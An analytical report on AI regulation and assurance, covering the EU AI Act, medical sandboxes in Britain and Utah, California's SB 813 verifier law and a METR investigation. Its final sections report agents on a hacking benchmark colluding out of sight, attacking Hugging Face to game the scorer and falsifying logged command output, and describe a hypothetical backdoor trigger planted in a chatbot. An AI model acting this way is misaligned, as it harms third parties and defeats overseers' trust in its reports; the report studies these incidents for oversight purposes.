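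Some other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess them:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Its provider |
| Software that identifies people by their faces from a distance | Its provider may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise, a notified body |
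| AI safety component in a medical device | Whoever the law on medical devices requires, often a notified body |
| General-purpose model sold by itself | Nobody, because no procedure exists |

The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the rule for face identification, which gives providers of biometric systems a strong reason to follow the standards. Providers of hiring tools don't have this incentive, because they can assess their own products whether or not they follow the standards.

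Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can require outside assessment instead of self-assessment for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Capacity is a constraint, because a body that is good at testing pacemakers may know little about language models. Regulation 2026/1744 lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on assessors.

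The regulation also introduced codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess, including one for generative AI and one that covers agents. These codes supplement those for regulated products and biometrics. There is no code for hiring, so even a notified body with proven expertise in language models would have no official role in assessing the Lyon tool.

### Why the model can't get a certificate

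The American developer could not obtain a certificate of conformity for its model. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI *system* meets the relevant requirements, and defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The Lyon company can test the tool against its stated purpose of ranking job applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such purpose to state.

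The EU attaches the certificate or declaration to the use. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models themselves, mostly after release. Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious of any model advertised as "certified under the AI Act".

The EU could still have created a narrower certificate for faults that can be tested for before anyone decides what to use the model for, such as a tendency to reveal memorised personal data. The Act requires tests of the most capable models for systemic risks, but the developer runs or commissions these tests and receives no certificate.

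### Which changes require a new assessment

The Lyon company must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Applied to the hiring tool, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The Lyon company redesigns the menu | No, unless it makes human oversight harder |
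| It moves to a new version of the model, following a plan in its original assessment | Probably not |
| The developer replaces the model unexpectedly, and the tool begins to rank older applicants lower | Yes |
| The Lyon company starts selling the tool for deciding promotions | Yes, if the first assessment covered only hiring |
| The supermarket rewrites the tool's instructions so that it rejects applicants without human review | Probably yes, and the supermarket becomes the provider |

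The third row is the most awkward for anyone who builds on a rented model. To prepare, the Lyon company could write into its first assessment that it will run every new version of the model on the same 1,000 applications, and adopt it only if agreement with the recruiters stays at 90% or above and the differences between groups do not grow. A new version that scored 92% and met the fairness condition would then be a planned change. If the developer withdrew the old version and the new one scored 84%, the company would have to fix the tool, switch to another model or stop selling.

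A vaguer plan, such as "we may update the model from time to time", should not count, because it would make the rule meaningless. The definition does not specify how detailed a plan must be, so authorities will have to decide case by case, and they should ask for a test and a threshold.

### Late standards and the Code of Practice

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into instructions a company can follow. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission requests a standard, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews the result. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The presumption can be rebutted, but without a standard the company has to justify its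 own methods.

The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national standards organisations. In February 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that work had accelerated since December, but that even the overview of how the standards fit together had not yet gone out for public comment. By October, CEN and CENELEC had apparently published only one of the harmonised standards.

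Those standards are for high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models.

A developer can use the Code to show how it meets its duties under the Act, at least until there is a harmonised standard. A developer that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. But the European Union states in the 2026 regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general legal validity, though the Commission must still publish its view of whether the Code is adequate.

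The Code can't replace the Lyon company's assessment either. A developer may follow every chapter and supply excellent documentation, and the finished tool may still rank women lower than equally qualified men. The documentation would help the company investigate, but the company would still have to test the tool on job applications.

Standards will strongly influence what companies do, so it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman rejected the charge of maladministration on 25 November 2026. She found in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance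 of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged it to press those bodies to be more transparent.

Her concern is justified. If a standard let providers choose their own measure of accuracy, self-assessment would be nearly as loose as it is with no standard. The people whom a hiring tool rejects are also unlikely to be present when engineers draft the standard.

### The new dates

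Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It made these changes:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
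| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The last of these rules is now in force and requires providers, with some exceptions, to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. Every model in the COMPL-AI study scored zero on this property.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the Lyon company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to supermarkets for years without an assessment. A tool built on a language model may lose this exemption quickly, because developers retire old models and authorities may treat a switch to a new one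 as a significant change in design.

### Was the postponement justified?

The European Union says the delay was mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the assessment arrangements were late. It argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. A small company that wrote its documentation in 2026 might have had to redo it when the standards appeared. It would also have had trouble getting advice in a country that had not yet appointed an authority.

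This argument is strongest for biometric systems. Without standards or Commission specifications, every provider of such a system would have needed a notified body, and there might not have been enough notified bodies.

The case for postponement is much weaker for hiring tools, which never needed a notified body. The Lyon company can compare how its tool treats men and women without a European standard, and the supermarket can appoint a supervisor or inform applicants without one. The EU could have kept the original date for duties like these and postponed only those that depend on standards.

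The delay also disadvantages applicants. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but someone whom a tool unfairly rejects in early 2027 may find that harder to prove, because the tool's provider does not yet have to keep the documentation and logs that the Act will require. Companies that prepared for the original date also lose some of their advantage over those that waited.

The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The fixed dates in the adopted regulation are easier to plan for, but they don't guarantee the standards will be ready. If CEN and CENELEC are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027, and companies may reasonably expect another postponement.

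### Testing before release

The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The Lyon company can therefore run a badly biased prototype on invented CVs without breaking the Act. This is sensible, since a company can't find faults in a prototype it isn't allowed to run. Other laws still apply, so the company would need a legal basis under data protection law to use real CVs.

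The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Ranking applicants for a real vacancy would count as real-world testing. The definition fits less well when a system accidentally acts outside its test environment, as some developers' agents have done, because the developer intended a laboratory test but the consequences are real. The legislators probably did not consider this case, and the Act would be clearer if the exemption explicitly ended where a test affects outsiders.

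The Act would require the Lyon company to have an approved testing plan and the applicants' informed consent before testing its tool on real people outside a sandbox. The company could normally test for up to six months, with one extension of the same length, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions.

Consent is a weak safeguard here, because an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse. Reversing a decision is also difficult once the company has hired someone else. A better design would have recruiters choose without seeing the tool's ranking, then compare their choices with it. The company would learn how the tool performs on real applications without anyone losing a job because of it.

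### How a sandbox works

Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, though countries may share one. A company in Lyon, for example, could apply to the French authority, which would have to use published, fair selection criteria and reply within three months. Small companies can generally take part for free.

The company and the authority would then agree on a plan that sets out the project's aims, conditions, methods and duration. Under the plan, the company might test the tool on old applications for two months, then have it rank new ones for three months without influencing the recruiters. Since the 2026 amendment, a single plan can cover both the sandbox and any real-world testing.

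During the project, officials advise the company on its legal duties and supervise the tests. Because the tool would process personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. If officials find a significant risk that the company can't reduce, they can suspend the tests or end the project.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. The company can use it as evidence in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account", which should speed up their work, but the report is not a certificate and does not create a presumption of conformity. Providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity, so for them the report is mainly useful as evidence if an authority asks questions later. The public may see the report only if the company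 and the authority both agree, so the most unfavourable reports will probably stay private.

The company remains liable for harm it causes to others during the tests, so an applicant who suffered harm could still sue. But if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaching the Act. This is reasonable, because a company that feared a fine would have little reason to show officials its problems.

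The 2026 regulation also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms such as LinkedIn. The Lyon company, which rents its model, would normally have to use a national sandbox. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority in the EU sandbox, although few of them develop their own general-purpose models.

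### Microsoft Copilot at a Norwegian university

A Norwegian project gives some idea of what a sandbox can establish about a product built on a language model. Norway is not an EU member, and its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, set up its sandbox before the AI Act existed. In 2024 Datatilsynet worked with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which wanted to know whether it could lawfully use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions and drafts text using an employee's emails, documents and calendar.

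The main problem, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed, was that the university had shared some documents too widely by mistake. Copilot can search whatever the employee has permission to open, so an innocent question about a colleague could bring up in seconds a personnel file in the wrong folder that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

Datatilsynet did not rule out Copilot but advised caution. An organisation should first put its access controls in order, decide which tasks the assistant is for, and check that it has a legal basis for each. It will usually need a formal assessment of the risks to people's privacy. It should then introduce the tool gradually, with a small group of users, and follow up on what happens.

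Another concern from NTNU's trial was that managers could use Copilot to evaluate employees' behaviour and performance. Under the AI Act, a system intended for that purpose is high-risk. A manager who adapted an office assistant to rate staff could therefore make the university a provider, just as the supermarket could become one by ranking applicants with a chatbot.

The project produced useful legal and practical advice, but no accuracy score, pass mark or approval. Another university could follow the same steps, but it could not rely on NTNU's results because its own files and permissions would differ. Microsoft also updates Copilot frequently, so even NTNU would have to keep checking it.

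## Medical trials: Britain's AI Airlock and Utah's prescribing pilot

Two medical sandboxes have gone further than the Norwegian project. In Britain's AI Airlock, one developer measured how often its note-taking software went beyond its intended purpose in real use. In Utah, an AI system has begun to prescribe acne treatments, and doctors will check less of its work as the pilot proceeds.

### How the AI Airlock works

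In Britain, AI with a medical purpose is a medical device and must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which suit products that do one defined thing and stay the same. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the AI Airlock in April 2024 to find out where those rules are hard to apply to AI.

MHRA accepted five of the 40 applications to the AI Airlock pilot, and four of the five finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and admitted seven of 51 applicants, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). MHRA chose products that raised questions it wanted to answer, such as when an update needs a new assessment, so the products are not a representative sample of medical AI.

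The AI Airlock tests products in up to three settings: simulation, virtual testing and real-world testing. MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes the simulation as a series of roundtable workshops with technology and regulatory experts. It involves no simulated patients. In virtual testing, the developer runs the product under controlled conditions. In real-world testing, the product runs on material from actual care. Four of the seven products in the second phase went through only the workshops.

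The figures from the second phase are the developers' own. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results.

### Answers from clinical guidelines

One pilot product, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, uses a language model to answer questions from clinical guidelines. According to the MHRA, the company wanted to know whether retrieval from a verified collection of documents would make such a tool easier to regulate. The main worry was fabricated answers, and the MHRA also held a workshop on them.

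As with GOV.UK Chat, an answer can match its source and still be wrong. For example, if a doctor asks about a child's dose, the search might return the adult guideline.

### TORTUS: when a note becomes a diagnosis

TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it starts to influence treatment and may fall under stricter rules. The distinction can be small. In an example from the MHRA, pointing out a low haemoglobin value is less clearly diagnostic than stating that someone appears to have iron deficiency anaemia, but both could change what a patient does.

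The developer, Tortus AI, tested two safeguards offline and then in a "shadow run", where software normally processes live cases without affecting care. The first safeguard, called the Shell, finds and removes fabricated content, and it worked in both settings. The second, the Context Guardrail, is meant to stop hostile instructions from manipulating the model. It significantly reduced out-of-scope content offline but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model. Offline testing alone would have overstated how much the guardrail helps in an ordinary clinic.

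Tortus found signs of out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. The Shell presumably accounts for most of the improvement. A 20% rate is still high for a product whose legal status depends on sticking to documentation, although these are only possible cases, and it is unclear how many could have harmed a patient.

TORTUS also achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, or about 11 errors per 1,000 items. Some of MHRA's expert advisers suggested that automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, which TORTUS narrowly misses. The clinicians among them conceded that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. If the 0.989 figure applies to single statements and errors are independent, a note with 30 statements has a 28% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.989³⁰). Precision doesn't count omissions, such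 as a penicillin allergy left out of the note.

### Safe Summarisation: testing every update

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool uses a language model to draft discharge summaries. In *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, Templeman-Coleman (2026) presents the project as an attempt to improve such a tool quickly while keeping patients safe. The team examined how to monitor the tool after release and update it without a full reassessment each time.

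Their answer was a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes a developer expects to make and the tests each one has to pass. It resembles the plan the Lyon company could write for its hiring tool. The NHS plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. Before switching to a newer model, the team would measure fabricated statements, completeness and faithfulness to the patient's record. A result below the threshold would block the switch, and a person would have to sign off any change that passed. The team would track the same measures in everyday use so it could compare each update with the previous version.

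The project mainly produced a design, and the programme report gives no error rate for the summaries. It found that automated measures need clinicians to calibrate them and that a model judge is not enough by itself. It also found that the same technical change can be minor or major. Replacing a model, for example, may matter little if the new one is from the same family but a great deal if it reasons differently.

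Setting the thresholds remains difficult because a statistically detectable change may not be medically important. Over 100,000 summaries, a rise in errors from 1.0% to 1.2% would be easy to detect, but the extra errors might all be harmless wording mistakes. A few summaries that omitted a blood thinner could kill someone while barely changing the error rate.

British law had no provision for such plans during the second phase. A draft amendment published in 2026 would add one, but only for products that an Approved Body (the British counterpart of an EU notified body) oversees. It would exclude devices in the lowest risk class, even though some of the Airlock's advisers pointed out that nobody verifies what those devices are for when they enter the market.

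### Numan: when wellness advice becomes medical

Numan's conversational assistant supports people who are trying to lose weight. It was considered only in a workshop, where participants discussed when such a product becomes a medical device. They were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but no longer comfortable when the assistant explained a particular user's blood results and remembered her symptoms over time as part of a clinical service. Each feature might be low-risk by itself, so a developer that reviews them one at a time could miss the point at which the product becomes a medical device.

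Participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed the question in general, but much less when they saw a concrete product. The workshop provides useful evidence about how experts judge such products, but it didn't test the replies of Numan's assistant, so it can't show how often the assistant gives bad advice.

### When doctors stop checking

Developers often rely on a doctor to catch the model's mistakes. Workshop participants expected this check to weaken as users get used to a reliable product, because someone who has read 200 good notes may only skim the next one. The MHRA therefore treats human oversight as something to monitor after release. Developers could track how long doctors spend on each draft and how much they edit. These measures are indirect, since a doctor may approve a draft quickly out of carelessness or because the draft was good.

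Work on DeepX AI, which helps to triage suspected skin cancers, explored whether a change plan could allow a staged reduction in how many of its results clinicians confirm. Even if the software stayed the same, its risks would change because clinicians would check fewer results. Utah is now trying a staged reduction of this kind with patients.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with another state regulator to relax a rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a 12-month pilot under such an agreement. Adults in Utah can use its app to get topical acne treatments without visiting a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that the system was already prescribing for some patients.

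The published accounts of the doctors' role differ. The first is from Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the second is from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | Press reports | State's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
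| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | The AI prescribes, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

The FAQ describes pilots of this type in general, which may explain the differences. It also says that a pilot can move to the second stage only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians and no missed "hard stops" (cases the system must block or pass to a person). A first stage of only 100 patients would be unlikely to produce that many cases. The signed agreement binds Nolla to an attached protocol, so the protocol takes precedence over either summary.

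### Is it a language model?

It is unclear whether Nolla's system uses a language model. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system works from facial images and structured clinical data, and can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance. Neither that report nor the state's FAQ mentions a language model. In a 2025 press release, reposted by Digital Media Net, the company contrasted itself with startups "plugging language models into existing systems", which suggests but does not prove that its system doesn't use one. A language model could still handle part of the conversation with patients.

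The pilot is therefore relevant here mainly as an example of a way to reduce human review, and good results would not show that a chatbot can safely prescribe.

### What each stage can show

Before the AI prescribes alone, doctors can measure how often they agree with it and stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. But 100 patients are too few to measure the agreement rate precisely. If the doctors agreed with 96 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 90% to 99%. The whole interval would be above the state's 95% threshold only if they agreed with all 100.

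Agreement may also be inflated, because a busy doctor who sees the AI's choice first may simply accept it. It would be better for some doctors to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's. Using two independent reviewers, as the FAQ requires, would also show how often doctors disagree with each other. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the other recommendations involved trivial differences in strength or serious mistakes.

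**When doctors review afterwards**, the pilot can show how the system behaves when no doctor checks its decisions before they reach the patient. Reviewing every decision still catches visible errors, but some patients may already have started treatment. The pilot can also record side effects and complaints. However, its stages depend on the number of patients, and acne treatments take weeks to work. If people sign up quickly, the 500th patient could arrive before the first 100 know whether their treatment helped.

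Once doctors check only a sample of prescriptions, they can still notice if a common error becomes more frequent, for instance after an update, but they will miss most isolated errors. If the system issued five dangerous prescriptions in a month and doctors checked a random 10% of all prescriptions, they would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). Finding the others depends on patients and pharmacists reporting problems. Utah requires companies to report severe harms within 24 hours, and a report pauses autonomous prescribing and brings back full human review.

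### Harms that 500 patients could miss

If none of 500 patients suffered a serious harm, the rule for trials without failures would support only the claim that such harms affect fewer than about 0.6% of patients. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

The pilot mainly needs to find harms from choosing the wrong patient or treatment. The drugs' side effects are a smaller worry, since doctors have prescribed these creams for decades. The system might mistake another skin disease for acne or overlook a skin cancer beside it, or a patient might not know she is pregnant. A missed cancer might not be discovered until after the pilot ends, and a doctor who reviewed the same poor photograph could miss it too.

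The results are also less certain for small groups of patients. If 25 of the 500 had very dark skin and the system made no serious mistakes with them, its rate of serious mistakes for that group could still be as high as 11%. The concern that good overall results can hide poor performance on some skin tones also came up at the Airlock's workshop on DeepX. Utah should therefore publish results by group, along with the number of patients in each.

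### Why a narrow purpose helps

Nolla's task is narrow enough for a tester to list most of the important cases. According to the state's FAQ, the system excludes patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. It can prescribe creams such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no pills. Before release, a tester could create test cases for a 17-year-old, a pregnant woman and a patient with severe acne, and confirm that the system refuses them every time. Doctors can also agree far more easily on what makes a good acne prescription than on what makes a good answer to an arbitrary medical question.

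A stated purpose does not by itself keep a model within scope. TORTUS also had one, and its model still produced signs of out-of-scope content in 39% of notes. Nolla's limits are more reliable if, as the company states, the software can select only from a fixed list, because then no request, however clever or confused, can produce a prescription for anything else. The system can still pick the wrong item on the list, and a fixed rule depends on accurate answers from the patient, so a 16-year-old who claims to be 18 might pass an age check.

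Limiting an AI to narrow tasks also helps only if testers count each task's cases separately. An earlier Utah pilot uses Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Originally, the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so many easy renewals could have led to lighter review for riskier drugs. Each group of drugs now has to reach 250 by itself.

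### Permission to test is not approval

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the Nolla pilot relief from specified rules but "does not constitute an endorsement or approval", although headlines said Utah had "approved" the pilot. Nolla may not imply in its advertising that Utah endorses the product, but it may make factual statements about the pilot, which a patient could easily mistake for an endorsement.

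Nolla's terms of service also can't exclude liability for medical harm caused by the system's output, and every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician. The office can end the agreement at any time. These conditions give the company reasons to be careful, but they are not evidence that the product works.

Doctors in Utah have also disputed whether the evidence justifies the freedom given to the Doctronic pilot. On 20 April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the office in a letter to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the regulators acknowledged in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

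Taking part in the Airlock is even further from approval. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the Airlock's tests as a snapshot of the developers' wider validation work. Developers can use what they learn to prepare for the ordinary assessment, which they must still go through. MHRA uses the findings to improve its guidance and passes them to a national commission that advises it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The Airlock's third phase, funded for three years from April 2026, is meant to turn more of the findings into specific regulatory changes.

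Utah can't fully authorize Nolla, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began.

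## California's SB 813 and who may verify AI

A company that wants an outside firm to test its chatbot has little help in judging which testers are competent. Singapore now accredits testers, and California will soon have its own way of recognising them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026, ten days after the state Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

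### What the law sets up

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which can be companies, universities or non-profits (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop the application requirements, the criteria for choosing verifiers and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The law sets no date for designating the first verifier, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying verifiers.

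Applicants must show their competence and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems in operation. It does not have to prescribe a test or a pass mark, so two designated verifiers could examine the same chatbot in different ways and disagree.

The law is unclear about what verifiers will examine. It defines them as AI auditors with expertise in assessing risk, and it defines AI auditors as those who conduct "covered AI audits". These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause lets verifiers register without auditing legal compliance.

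The definition of an audit also changed in late August. Before then, an audit would have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). For example, California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Under the old wording, an auditor would naturally have typed messages expressing such thoughts and read the replies. Under the new wording, an auditor could check that the protocol exists and that somebody is responsible for it. A good auditor would do both, but the definition no longer implies that the auditor should check the replies.

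A verifier may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier reaches its conclusions free of the company's control.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell covered audits. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. Earlier drafts also barred them from joining a client within 12 months of an audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official digest of the final law mentions neither restriction, only a general ban on relationships that would impair independence.

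SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. The law expressly provides that an audit is not a condition of releasing or using an AI system in California.

### How the legal reward shrank

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records. A month later Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI, and offered certified companies a large legal benefit. Later drafts reduced it:

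| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but evidence can overturn this |
| January 2026 | No stated effect |
| July 2026 and the final law | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

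The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the first version with a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the March draft, the family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable. Under the May draft, they could have sued the developer if they had evidence of carelessness, and the fleet owner would have had no special protection. Under the final law, the court can consider an audit along with everything else.

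The committee argued that near-total immunity would leave a certified company with little reason to keep looking for faults. It also feared a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to attract clients. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Supporters replied that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency, which is a reason to use those experts but doesn't justify immunity.

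The final clause probably adds little to existing law. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 draft, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it, because an injured customer could cite a warning the company ignored.

Companies also can't yet know which audits would help them in court. The clause covers those that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the June 2026 draft would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and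 neither set of standards. Instead, the agency is to consider existing standards and consult working groups.

### A $400,000 investigation

An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the resources that serious outside scrutiny requires. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

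METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. That was too much to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

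METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free model usage worth roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the usage went to experiments and to work on the messages. The $400,000 doesn't include the investigators' salaries. A routine test of a narrow application should cost far less, as Singapore's pilot showed, but a verifier that has to read thousands of long agent transcripts could face similar costs.

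Stan points out that the free credits were for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If related models tend to overlook the same things, they could miss evidence about each other. Also checking the transcripts with another developer's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product process its confidential transcripts.

### How independent was it?

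OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

The limits on scope were more serious. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the contractor from Redwood, says the investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned fixes were adequate. A customer deciding whether to keep using OpenAI's agents would want to know all of this. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show that they won't do it again.

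METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who refuses a fee can therefore still depend on the company for data, computing and future invitations.

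A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets, imposed by law if necessary. This would be the right model for serious incidents, because a company has the strongest reason to restrict an investigation when the findings are likely to be worst.

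SB 813 would probably allow METR's financial arrangement, since the credits did not depend on the findings. The redactions are harder to judge, because the law covers a verifier's freedom to reach its own conclusions, which METR had, but gives verifiers no right to see particular evidence or to publish what they find.

### What different kinds of access reveal

The argument over access goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access provides information such as training data, code and internal test results.

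Suppose someone has tampered with the training data of a bank's chatbot so that it recommends a fraudulent fund whenever a customer types a particular three-word phrase. A tester who can only send prompts can measure how often the chatbot gives bad advice in response to ordinary questions, which is useful, but will almost certainly miss the phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, so a tester who tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

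A tester with access to the model's internals can use software to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the answer towards the fraudulent fund, and search in that direction rather than guess. The tester can also train a copy of the model further, which may reveal abilities that its refusals normally hide. Neither method is guaranteed to find the phrase, and even if one does, the model's internals won't show who planted it or whether the developer knew.

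The tester can answer some of those questions from documents and records. Searching the training data for the fund's name might turn up the phrase, and internal test results might show that an employee had already reported the problem. But the company writes and selects most of its documents, and automatic logs can be wrong. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined, agents had falsified some of the recorded output of their commands. All the cases the team saw were small and easy to notice, but a verifier can't assume that others will be.

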